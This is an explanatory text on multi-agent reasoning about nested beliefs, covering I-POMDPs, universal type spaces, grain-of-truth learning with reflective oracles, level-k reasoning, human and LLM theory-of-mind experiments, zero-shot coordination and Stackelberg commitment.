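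## Does the chain of beliefs about beliefs have to stop?

The designer of an I-POMDP picks the level at which the nesting of beliefs stops, and nothing in the agents' situation makes one level the right one. If each agent's best action depends on what the other will do, agent $i$ has a reason to care what $j$ believes, what $j$ believes that $i$ believes, and so on. Ely and Pęski (2006) recount in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* that Harsanyi thought this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectation" was the main reason the theory of games with private information had made so little progress.

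### Packing the chain into a type

Harsanyi's solution was to give each agent a set of possible types. Each type has a probability distribution over the state of the world and the other agents' types, and an agent knows its own type but not the others'. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is the same construction as treating an unknown parameter of an MDP as part of a hidden state, which turns the MDP into a POMDP.

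Suppose two agents in the tiger problem have each listened once. Each has two possible types: it heard a growl from the left or from the right. An agent that heard one from the left has these beliefs:

| Level | Belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | The tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. |
| 2 | With probability 0.745, my partner gives "left" a probability of 0.85. Otherwise, it gives "left" a probability of 0.15. |
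| 3 | With probability 0.745, my partner is 74.5% sure that I give "left" a probability of 0.85. Otherwise, it is only 25.5% sure of that. |

The fourth level needs no new information, and neither does the hundredth. Two types per agent, with four probabilities each, generate the whole chain.

Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, asked whether types can represent every such chain. If $S$ is the set of possible states and there are $n$ agents, they needed a set of types $T$ that satisfies

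$$T = \Delta(S \times T^{\,n-1}),$$

where $\Delta(X)$ is the set of probability distributions over $X$. The equation looks circular because $T$ is on both sides. Mertens and Zamir built $T$ from the bottom up, starting with beliefs about $S$, then adding beliefs about $S$ and the others' first-level beliefs, and so on. They kept only the chains whose levels agree with each other. For example, an agent can't give "left" a probability of 0.85 at the first level if its second-level probabilities for "left" add up to 0.6. Under mild conditions on $S$, every consistent chain corresponds to a type in the resulting set, which they called the universal type space.

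Even a complete chain of beliefs may not determine what the agents should do. Ely and Pęski give an example with two agents and two equally likely states. Each agent chooses *a*, *b* or a safe action that always pays 0. In the first state, each earns 1 if they both choose *a* or both choose *b*. In the second, each earns 1 if one chooses *a* and the other *b*. Otherwise, anyone who chose *a* or *b* loses 10. With no further information, choosing *a* or *b* earns at best $(1-10)/2 = -4.5$ on average, so both agents should play safe.

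Suppose each agent now gets a private signal, plus or minus, and the signals match in the first state and differ in the second. One signal alone reveals nothing about the state, so each agent still thinks the states are equally likely, knows that the other thinks so too, and so on at every level. But if both choose *a* after a plus and *b* after a minus, they earn 1 every time. Ely and Pęski distinguish the situations with and without signals by using a richer chain, which includes what each agent would believe if it learned the other's information.

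### Why the universal type space is not an algorithm

The tiger has only two possible positions, but a first-level belief about its position can be any number between 0 and 1. There are uncountably many such numbers, so there are uncountably many types. A program is a finite string of symbols, so programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Most types therefore have no program that computes their beliefs. Most policies are uncomputable too, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. A deterministic policy that chooses between two actions and observes nothing is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and almost all such sequences are uncomputable.

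Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid part of this problem by considering only computable models of the other agent, but with unlimited nesting an algorithm can still only approach the optimal solution. Mertens and Zamir prove that a finite set of types can approximate any consistent set of beliefs as closely as desired. This gives some support for using finite models, although similar beliefs do not always lead to similar behaviour.

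### The grain of truth

An agent could instead start with a countable list of policies its partner might follow and learn from experience which one is right. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which this works in infinitely repeated games where the agents see each other's actions. Each agent must give a positive probability, however small, to the policies the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer called this a grain of truth. If every agent also acts optimally on its beliefs, their play eventually comes as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium.

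A short calculation shows why a small probability is enough. Suppose an agent's partner follows a deterministic policy, and the agent's prior gives that policy a probability of 0.001. The product of the probabilities the agent gave to each move its partner made can then never fall below 0.001. Ten probabilities of 0.5 or less would bring the product below 0.001, so the agent can give a probability of 0.5 or less to the move its partner then makes at most nine times.

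The condition is hard to meet when both agents learn in this way, because each agent's best response must be on the other's list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a certain step, or until the partner defects, and then defects forever. One policy never defects first. Whatever an agent believes about which of these policies it faces, its best response is also in the class. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is added, the best response may fall outside the class.

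The class of all computable policies is much larger, but it fails too. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first agent uses a program to predict the second. The second can run the same program and show whichever side the first considers less likely. This policy is computable, so it belongs to the class. But the first agent gives each of the policy's moves a probability of at most 0.5, so the agent's prior cannot have given the policy any positive probability.

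More computing power doesn't solve the problem if the partner gets it too. Computer scientists study this with oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no ordinary program can. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that giving everyone the same deterministic oracle only recreates the problem at a higher level, because the best predictor's forecasts still can't be computed with that oracle. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) notes that ordinary random choices don't make it possible to predict every opponent exactly either.

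### How a reflective oracle closes the loop

A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a probability $p$, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer 1 if the true probability is above $p$ and 0 if it is below $p$. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. When a program might run forever, the oracle divides the probability of that happening between the possible outputs.

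The random answers prevent a version of the liar paradox. Leike and colleagues consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers 1 and outputs 1 if it answers 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer 1, which would make $1-q$ equal to 0. If $1-q$ were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer 0, which would make $1-q$ equal to 1. The only consistent solution is $q = 0.5$.

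Leike and colleagues then take the class of all policies that a program with random bits and access to the oracle can follow. They prove that it contains the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. An agent choosing between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1, can ask about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1}{2}.$$

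If $\alpha$ is better, this is above 0.5 and the oracle answers 1. If $\beta$ is better, the oracle answers 0. If they are equally good, the oracle may choose at random, which does no harm.

The contrarian in matching pennies is also in the class, so the predictor can now give the contrarian a positive probability, which means it can't keep being wrong. Its prediction must eventually settle at a probability of exactly 0.5 for each move, where the oracle's answer can be random, making the contrarian's move random too.

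This is compatible with two well-known impossibility results that it seems to contradict. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, if a class of policies meets certain conditions, its members cannot both learn to predict each other and have nearly optimal responses available. One condition is that for every randomising policy, the class also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the original gives some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that the reflective class violates this condition. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that learning fails in games like matching pennies if the rewards are changed by small random amounts, because the two actions then almost never have exactly the same value and the agents stop randomising. Their argument requires arbitrary real numbers, so it does not apply to the reflective class, which is countable.

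The 2016 paper focused on agents that don't know what game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote that paper, found that it had not fully proved the case Kalai and Lehrer studied, in which agents play a known repeated game, and they supplied the missing proof.

When the game is unknown, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one agent repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the time, and the second could do much better by changing its policy. But if each begins with a strong belief that any deviation leads to zero reward forever, neither ever experiments. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent picks a possible environment at random according to its beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then picks again. If all the agents do this, each policy becomes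 close to a best response with probability approaching 1.

None of this is a practical method. A reflective oracle can be limit-computable, meaning a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but the program can't in general tell when they have settled. Kusum has since shown that a predictor based on such an oracle can learn a partial regularity, such as a rule that every second symbol repeats the one before, even if the rest of the sequence follows no computable rule. This could help with a partner who is predictable only in some respects.

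*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where, under the standard analysis, it should defect.

A bigger limitation is that every agent must use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers when two actions are tied. Agents that share one have in effect already agreed on which of several consistent sets of mutual predictions to use. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, although they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The mathematics therefore shows that the endless chain can be consistent,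 but not how two strangers would arrive at the same version of it.

### Three ways to stop

A team can avoid the problem by fixing the joint policy in advance, as in a Dec-POMDP. If everyone follows it, agent $i$ doesn't need to know what $j$ believes about $i$, because $j$'s history determines $j$'s action. When one party commits to an announced policy, the chain ends in a similar way for whoever responds to that policy.

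Another approach is to derive every level of belief from one model of the world. Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling, in *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs* (2008), study agents whose policies depend on their beliefs, for example "open the right door if the tiger is on the left with a probability above 0.8". To predict what such an agent will do, its partner has to know what the agent believes. The method assumes that all agents start with the same prior and model, and that everyone knows all the policies. A program can then keep a list of what may have happened and what each agent may have seen, and calculate beliefs at any level as needed.

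In their version of the tiger problem, one agent can hear the tiger but can't open doors, and the other can open doors but hears only the first agent's signals. The first agent never sees a door open, so it has to track its partner's beliefs to work out when the tiger has moved and the evidence it gathered earlier is out of date.

The list of possible histories grows exponentially, but the program can shorten it without losing accuracy. It drops events that everyone knows are impossible, merges histories that lead to the same beliefs, and starts over whenever the agents are certain to agree about the current state. In the tiger problem, these steps together kept each update to a fraction of a second, however long the agents had been acting. In a box-pushing problem, the exact program could not get past the fifth step, but keeping only the 100 most likely entries in each distribution gave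 good estimates in an acceptable time. The method updates beliefs under policies that someone has already written, so it doesn't find good ones.

The remaining option is to stop the chain at a finite level. This needs no shared model or agreement, but each agent must assume that its partner reasons less deeply than it does.

### When does a finite cut do harm?

A level-$k$ agent's mistake about a partner at level $k$ or above sometimes doesn't change its action. In the creaking-door game, after two matching growls, a level-0 agent is 95% sure where the tiger is instead of 97%, but with one step left it should open a door either way.

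The mistake may also shrink as the levels increase. Suppose two agents each want to choose a number equal to 10 plus half of the other's number, and a level-0 agent chooses 0. Agents at levels 1 to 5 choose 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and 19.375, approaching the equilibrium of 20. A level-5 agent that meets another level-5 agent should have chosen about 19.69, so it is wrong by about 0.31. Each extra level halves this error, but would double it if the agents wanted 10 plus *twice* the other's number.

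In other games, more depth never helps. If two devices on a shared channel reason at the same level, raising that level only switches them between both staying silent and colliding. In matching pennies, suppose level-0 agents show heads. The agent that wants to match then shows heads at level 1, tails at levels 2 and 3, heads at levels 4 and 5, and so on. At any level, it loses every round to a partner exactly one level above it, whereas it would lose only half the time if it tossed its coin.

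Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 shows that a long but finite chain of beliefs can lead to different behaviour from an endless one. Two agents each choose A or B, and A is the right choice on most days. Each earns 1 if both make the right choice. An agent that chooses B while the other chooses A loses 2, and all other payoffs are 0. Only the first agent sees which choice is right that day. When it is B, the first agent's computer automatically sends a message, the other's computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. If each message is lost with probability 0.01, about 100 get through on average.

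If the second agent receives nothing, it is probably an A day, so it chooses A. If the first agent's computer has sent a message and received no reply, either the message was lost (probability 0.01) or the reply was (0.0099). A lost message is slightly more likely, and in that case the second agent will choose A. Choosing B would therefore lose about 0.5 on average, so the first agent chooses A too. The same argument applies to an agent whose first confirmation got no reply, and then to every later message. Agents that apply this argument at every step choose A even after 100 messages. If it were common knowledge that it was a B day, both could safely choose B.

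Two agents that cut the chain at a finite level can do better here. Suppose a level-0 agent chooses B whenever it has seen that it is a B day or has received a message. Each extra level only makes an agent wait for roughly one more message, so two level-5 agents almost always coordinate on B. But whether the cut is harmful depends on the partner as well as the game, because a level-5 agent whose partner follows the whole argument will usually choose B alone and lose 2.

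It also matters why an agent stops reasoning. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a hard limit on how far a player can reason from a belief that the other player doesn't reason very far. An agent with a hard limit will behave the same way whoever it meets, while one that underestimates its partner could reason further if it changed its mind about that partner. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* extends types to chains of any finite or infinite depth, so a model can include uncertainty about how deeply others reason. But no single type space then contains all the others, whereas the universal type space does when every chain is infinite.

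An agent can learn what its partner will do without reproducing the partner's reasoning. The grain of truth condition applies to the partner's policy, regardless of the reasoning behind it. If a level-5 partner's behaviour matches that of a machine with a few internal states, a level-1 agent that includes such machines among its models can learn to predict that behaviour.

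## How well do people and machines reason about what others believe?

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want *theory of mind*. Second-order theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think about someone else's beliefs, including one's own. People can't solve an I-POMDP in their heads, but they may act as if they reason to some level of nesting. Researchers can test this with games in which players who reason to different levels make different choices.

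### How many levels do people use?

The psychologist Adam Goodie published a study of this kind with Prashant Doshi and Diana Young in 2012. Participants played short games in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or move on. In an example with made-up payoffs, player 1 can stop at A or move to B, player 2 can then stop at B or move to C, and player 1 can finally stop at C or move to D.

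| Game ends at | Player 1's chance of winning | Player 2's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.2 |

From C, player 1 will move to D. A short-sighted player 2 compares only B with C, moves to C, and gets a 0.2 chance of winning. A player 2 who predicts player 1's last move stops at B instead. Player 1 should therefore move at the start against a short-sighted opponent, which gives player 1 a 0.8 chance of winning. Against a predictive opponent, player 1 should stop at A for a 0.6 chance, since moving would give only 0.4. Player 1's opening choice therefore shows which kind of opponent player 1 expects.

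A longer version of the game allows a third type of opponent, the "super-predictive" one, who also takes player 1's predictions into account. Choosing well against this opponent requires three levels of reasoning. The participants thought they were playing another person, but the experimenters had programmed the opponent to play as one of the three types.

How deeply people reasoned depended on the game. When the two players' payoffs were not directly opposed, most people reasoned at the first or second level, more often the first. In competitive games like the example, where one player's gain is the other's loss, people's choices were consistent with up to three levels. These games are easier to think about because one number per outcome describes both players' interests. In a University of Georgia news release, Goodie said that people reason this deeply "fairly easily and automatically"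 if the game is simple and competitive.

### Do I-POMDPs predict what people choose?

Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, fitted I-POMDPs to the data from the longer games. They had to make the ideal agent more human in two ways. First, people learned slowly about their opponents, so the model gives new evidence too little weight. If $b(\theta)$ is the probability that the opponent has type $\theta$, the update is

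$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\Pr(\text{observed move} \mid \theta)^{\gamma}.$$

An ordinary Bayesian has $\gamma = 1$, while the fitted values in the fullest model were between 0.05 and 0.22. At 0.22, a move that is ten times as likely from one type as from another shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.7.

Second, people made mistakes, so the model gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$, where $U$ is the action's expected payoff. With $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and with a large $\lambda$ it is almost always the action with the highest expected payoff. In the fullest model, the participant also expects the opponent to make mistakes.

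For comparison, Qu and colleagues fitted a model with no theory of mind. It uses fictitious play, predicting the opponent's next move from how often the opponent has made each move before. The table gives each model's mean squared error on data not used to fit it. "Choices" refers to how often participants chose correctly against their opponent, and "predictions" to how well they predicted its moves.

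| Model | Choices, short-sighted opponent | Choices, super-predictive opponent | Predictions, short-sighted opponent | Predictions, super-predictive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP, opponent makes mistakes | 0.0014 | 0.0009 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| I-POMDP, opponent makes no mistakes | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |
| Fictitious play | 0.0123 | 0.0082 | 0.0103 | 0.0120 |

The errors from fictitious play were roughly five to twelve times as large. Against short-sighted opponents, fictitious play did worse than a model that guessed at random. Allowing for the opponent's mistakes significantly improved the fit in only the first of the four columns. Qu and colleagues suggest that some participants interpreted a surprisingly short-sighted move as a mistake.

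The I-POMDPs had an advantage, though, because they started with the same three opponent types that the experimenters had programmed. Fictitious play is also a weak baseline, since it ignores the payoffs. And a good fit doesn't show that people were thinking about beliefs, because a player can find the right reply to a super-predictive opponent by working backwards from the last decision, without considering what anyone believes.

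Other studies give more reason for doubt. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* examined children and adults playing matching pennies. Many appeared to use theory of mind, but the analysis often classified players as only reacting to the previous round. *Socially smart software agents entice people to use higher order* reports that people have not usually shown higher-order theory of mind on their own in strategic games, although playing against a suitable software opponent can lead them to use it.

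Motives can also be hard to separate from depth of reasoning. In a game where one player invests money with another, a large investment may come from generosity or from a careful prediction of how the other will respond. Ray's *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games* therefore classifies 200 players using a POMDP-based model that includes both unselfish motives and limited levels of reasoning.

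People can probably reason to the third level when the game is simple and they have a reason to, but the evidence that they normally do so is much weaker.

### Why do agents that train together fail with strangers?

Machines often learn to cooperate through self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. An agent trained this way can work extremely well with its copy but still fail with a new partner.

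*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple card game to show why agents trained separately can fail to coordinate. Two players each pick one of five coloured cards, and they earn 1 if they pick the same card. "Always pick green" is a perfect joint policy, but so is "always pick purple", and each training run settles on one of these conventions more or less by accident. If every convention is equally likely, agents from two separate runs will match only one time in five.

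Let $\pi_1^1$ and $\pi_1^2$ be the two players' policies from the first training run, and $\pi_2^1$ and $\pi_2^2$ those from the second. If $J$ is the expected total reward, the self-play score of the first run is $J(\pi_1^1, \pi_1^2)$. The cross-play score swaps the partners:

$$J_{XP} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\big].$$

In the card game, standard training gives a self-play score of about 1 and a cross-play score of about 0.2.

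Deeper reasoning about beliefs would not solve this problem, because the two strangers still have to choose between several equally good equilibria.

Most remedies are meant to stop agents from forming private conventions. Other-play shuffles the colours and positions differently for each agent during training, so "pick green" no longer leads both to the same card. Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, which keeps those actions from acquiring a private meaning. High-entropy training gives agents a large bonus for acting unpredictably. According to Benintendi and colleagues, it has achieved the best cross-play score, which measures how well agents from separate training runs play together, in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

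These methods can leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. In the five-card game, other-play agents scored no better than chance, even with their training partners.

Benintendi and colleagues add a signal based on joint attention, the human ability to notice that two people are looking at the same thing. At each step, an agent sees which parts of the scene its partner's neural network gave most weight to at the previous step. An extra training term pushes the agent's attention towards the objects its partner will focus on next. In the card game, the agents have seven steps to settle their attention on one card before they choose.

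The researchers also tested the method in two harder games. In the foraging game, two agents must pick up each apple together. In the cooking game, only one agent sees the recipe, so the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries.

| Game | Standard training, self-play | Standard training, cross-play | Joint attention, self-play | Joint attention, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
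| Cards | about 1 | about 0.2 | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| Foraging | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Cooking | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

When agents with standard training changed partners, their scores fell by 36% in foraging and 38% in cooking. The scores of agents with joint attention fell by 3% and 8%. But in cooking, the agents with joint attention did worse with their own partners than the standard agents did with theirs. Their cross-play lead in cooking was also small over the best rival method, high-entropy training, which scored 125.3 with a standard error of 14.4.

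The card result shows the value of an extra communication channel more than that of a better training method. Without the attention signal, the agents learn nothing about each other before they choose, so no method that treats the cards as interchangeable could do better than chance. When Benintendi and colleagues removed the signal, the score fell back to chance.

The "strangers" in these tests were also fairly similar, since they had trained with the same method in the same game and differed only in their random starting conditions. Benintendi and colleagues did not test their agents with people.

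### Can language models act on private information?

The classic test of theory of mind is a question about a false belief. Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. Where will Anna look first? *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for language models. Early reports found that models did about as well as people on such questions. Later tests found that small changes to the story could make models answer wrongly, and that they scored below people on larger benchmarks. Most of these tests date from 2022 to 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

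Even a perfect score on a test of reasoning about beliefs would not show that a model can apply that reasoning in a shared task. A test question specifies whose belief matters, whereas in a shared task the model has to detect that its partner lacks some information, predict what the partner will do as a result, and choose its own action accordingly.

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested this with a building task. A person and a robot, who can talk to each other, take turns placing nine pieces on a small grid. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both pictures. The researchers describe the task as a Dec-POMDP, but instead of solving it exactly, they use a language model to plan the robot's moves and an ordinary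 program to reject any that are physically impossible.

The robot also keeps a belief about the person's picture. For each of four candidate pictures, the language model predicts what someone with that picture as their goal would do, then compares the prediction with what the person has done so far. This is a rough version of the I-POMDP's belief update that uses a language model instead of an exact planner.

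Five graduate students each worked with three robots. The first robot used the full system, the second used the same system without the belief about the person's picture, and the third used policies learned through self-play. The students rated their trust before the experiment, averaging 68.6, and again after working with each robot.

| Robot | Average steps | Students who finished | Trust afterwards |
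|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Self-play policy | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The other four students gave up on the self-play robot after eight to fourteen steps because its behaviour frustrated them, so its average of 10.2 isn't a completion time. In simulation, two self-play policies finished the task together in all ten attempts, in five steps on average. The gap between self-play and cross-play also appears when the unfamiliar partners are people.

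The language model's own ability is harder to judge. In simulation, two language-model planners finished 60% of their attempts within the 15-step limit, and a language model paired with a self-play policy never finished. Every student finished with the language-model robots, so the students probably did much of the coordinating, perhaps by making spoken suggestions. The robot used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that the researchers chose for its speed and low cost, so a stronger model might do much better.

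A robot can also choose actions that make a person's goal easier to infer. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), robots steer people towards points where people with different goals would act differently.

### Does an explicit model of beliefs help?

Researchers disagree about whether a machine should represent other agents' beliefs explicitly or just learn to predict their actions. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that remove the belief model and keep everything else the same.

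One such comparison is between the two language-model robots in the building task. The five students needed 26 steps in total with goal inference and 32 without it. The difference is in the expected direction, but one difficult session could account for most of it. The inference was also fairly easy, because the true picture was always among the four candidates.

Doering and colleagues ran a larger test with simulated pedestrians, who walk to one of 24 places such as a food shop or a classroom. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. A neural network receives the pedestrian's earlier walks and part of the current one, and predicts the destination. The full version first estimates the pedestrian's desires and beliefs, then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path.

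Removing the belief estimate changed accuracy on the standard tests by less than one percentage point, while removing the desire estimate lowered it much more. Past walks already show where a pedestrian tends to go, so a separate estimate of beliefs adds little as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

The explicit structure helped more when the pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were not in the training data. The table shows how often each method's top choice was correct for new pedestrians of this kind.

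| Method | Half the path seen | Whole path seen |
|---|---|---|
| Current path only | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| Current path and earlier walks | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| The same, also trained to estimate desires and beliefs | 28.8% | 44.9% |
| Prediction based on the estimated desires and beliefs | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Hand-built goal inference | 39.8% | 94.2% |

The third and fourth methods learned from the same information about desires and beliefs, but only the fourth had to base its prediction on its estimates of them. This raised its accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from beliefs rather than desires. The network was also poor at detecting false beliefs, scoring 33% on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

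The hand-built method did best, even though it doesn't represent beliefs. It combines how often the pedestrian has visited each place with the knowledge that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. An accurate model of how someone moves can therefore be more useful than a rough model of their beliefs.

ROTE, the system in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), predicts an agent's actions without modeling its beliefs or goals. It prompts a language model to write many short programs that could explain what the agent has done so far, such as "patrol the edge of the room" or "pick up toys and put them on chairs". It then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that best match the agent's actions, and predicts the next action from the weighted programs. In I-POMDP terms, these programs are subintentional models that a machine writes as needed.

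ROTE predicted actions significantly better than a system that infers beliefs and goals, both in a grid world and in a household simulator. It also matched the average accuracy of 25 people who predicted what other people would do in the grid world. Once ROTE has found a good program, it can run it for many steps with almost no computation, whereas the belief-based system has to repeat its inference at each step.

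The grid-world test suited ROTE, because the researchers had asked people to act out ten simple routines. People still predicted some of the behaviour better than ROTE did, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE and the belief-based system differ in many ways besides the use of beliefs, so comparing them is less informative than removing one part of a single system. The comparison does show that predicting behaviour well doesn't always require an explicit model of the mind behind it.

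A partner's next move should be harder to predict from its past behaviour when the situation keeps changing, for example when the payoffs differ in every round, but what the partner wants may stay the same. Qi and Vul, in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, argue that games that vary require theory of mind, while the standard games of game theory are too simple to require it. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, likewise found in simulations that higher-order theory of mind helped most when negotiations were hard to predict.

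Overall, the evidence favours simple prediction for routine behaviour and modelling beliefs explicitly for situations unlike those already seen. But most of these comparisons involve a single layer of belief or desire, so they provide little evidence about nested beliefs.

### What if the aim is to correct a belief?

A machine may also need to know what a person believes in order to change that belief. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tested this with second-order theory of mind. People taught a software agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins, for example that red cards go in the first bin, blue in the second and green in either. The teacher placed one card at a time, and the agent responded by stating what it had understood.

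Teachers who know the rule can easily forget what the agent doesn't know. They may keep placing red and blue cards without ever showing that shape is irrelevant. The agent uses an I-POMDP to track what the teacher probably thinks it has learned, including the effects of two common biases: focusing on cards that resemble the rule and expecting feedback that confirms it. If the agent detects a mistaken belief, it says what it thinks the teacher is trying to show and names another possibility it hasn't ruled out. It tracks the nested beliefs but does not solve the full planning problem.

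Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, each of whom taught three agents. One agent used a second-order model, which included the teacher's beliefs. The other two didn't model those beliefs, but they sometimes gave two statements at once so that saying less wouldn't put them at a disadvantage. One of the two did this whenever the second-order model would have, and the other did it at random times.

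After two-statement feedback, people chose significantly more informative cards for the second-order agent than for either of the others. One of those others gave feedback at the same times as the second-order agent, so the content must have mattered too. People also rated the second-order agent's feedback more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others).

People taught better, but this did not save a significant amount of time or make them more confident that the agent had understood them. Many said the agents were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell the agents apart. Callaghan and colleagues think the task may have been too easy, because many people found a good way of teaching whichever agent they had.

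## What changes when one party commits to a policy first?

An I-POMDP agent has to infer its partner's policy from limited evidence. The partner can remove this guesswork by announcing a binding policy first. Game theorists call the party that commits the "leader" and the party that responds the "follower". These are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed them in 1934.

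### A worse action can be a better commitment

Jain, Pita and colleagues, in *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security*, use a game with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader should play A, which earns 1 more than B whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays C, so the leader gets 2.

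If the leader commits to B, the follower's best response is D, and the leader gets 3. B is still the worse row in each column, but committing to it changes which column the follower chooses.

The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. If it plays A with probability $p$, the follower expects $p$ from C and $2(1-p)$ from D, so D is a best response as long as $p \le 2/3$. The leader then earns

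$$4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 11/3, or about 3.67.

At exactly 2/3, the follower is indifferent between C and D. By the usual convention, it breaks ties in the leader's favour, so it plays D. An optimal commitment under this convention, together with the follower's response, is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Without the convention, the leader could get a payoff as close as it liked to 11/3 but never reach it.

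von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that a leader who can randomise does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The basic reason is that it can always commit to its own part of the equilibrium. Without randomisation, commitment can do harm. In matching pennies, a player who commits to heads loses every time, while one who commits to tossing the coin still wins half the time.

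How much a leader gains by committing first depends on the game. *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, describes a game in which the leader earns a tiny amount $\epsilon$ without commitment and $1-\epsilon$ with it. In randomly generated games, however, most of the leader's advantage over an even-handed bargain came from picking its favourite equilibrium. Commitment added little more, and its value fell as the number of actions grew.

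### What does each side have to solve?

Once the follower knows the leader's policy $\pi_L$, the leader is part of its environment, like any other agent with a fixed policy. If both sides can see the state and the leader reacts to nothing else, the follower's MDP has the transition function

$$T_F(s,a_F,s') = \sum_{a_L} \pi_L(a_L \mid s)\,T(s,a_L,a_F,s'),$$

and it can average its rewards in the same way. With hidden information, it faces a POMDP instead.

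*Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) gives the example of a boat that patrols five targets in a harbour. An attacker can see where the boat is and knows the probabilities of its next move. At each step, the attacker can attack one target or wait. Suppose a target is worth 1 and the boat will move there next with probability 0.3. Attacking now earns 0.7 on average. If the boat is certain to be out of reach one step later and the discount factor is 0.9, waiting earns 0.9, so it is better.

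The leader's problem has another optimisation inside it:

$$\max_{\pi_L}\ \max_{\pi_F \in BR(\pi_L)} V_L(\pi_L, \pi_F),$$

where $BR(\pi_L)$ is the set of the follower's best responses and $V_L$ is the leader's expected total reward. For a one-shot game, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to solve this in polynomial time. The leader considers each of the follower's actions in turn and finds the best commitment that makes that action a best response. In the example, C requires $p \ge 2/3$ and earns the leader at most 2, while D requires $p \le 2/3$ and earns at most 11/3.

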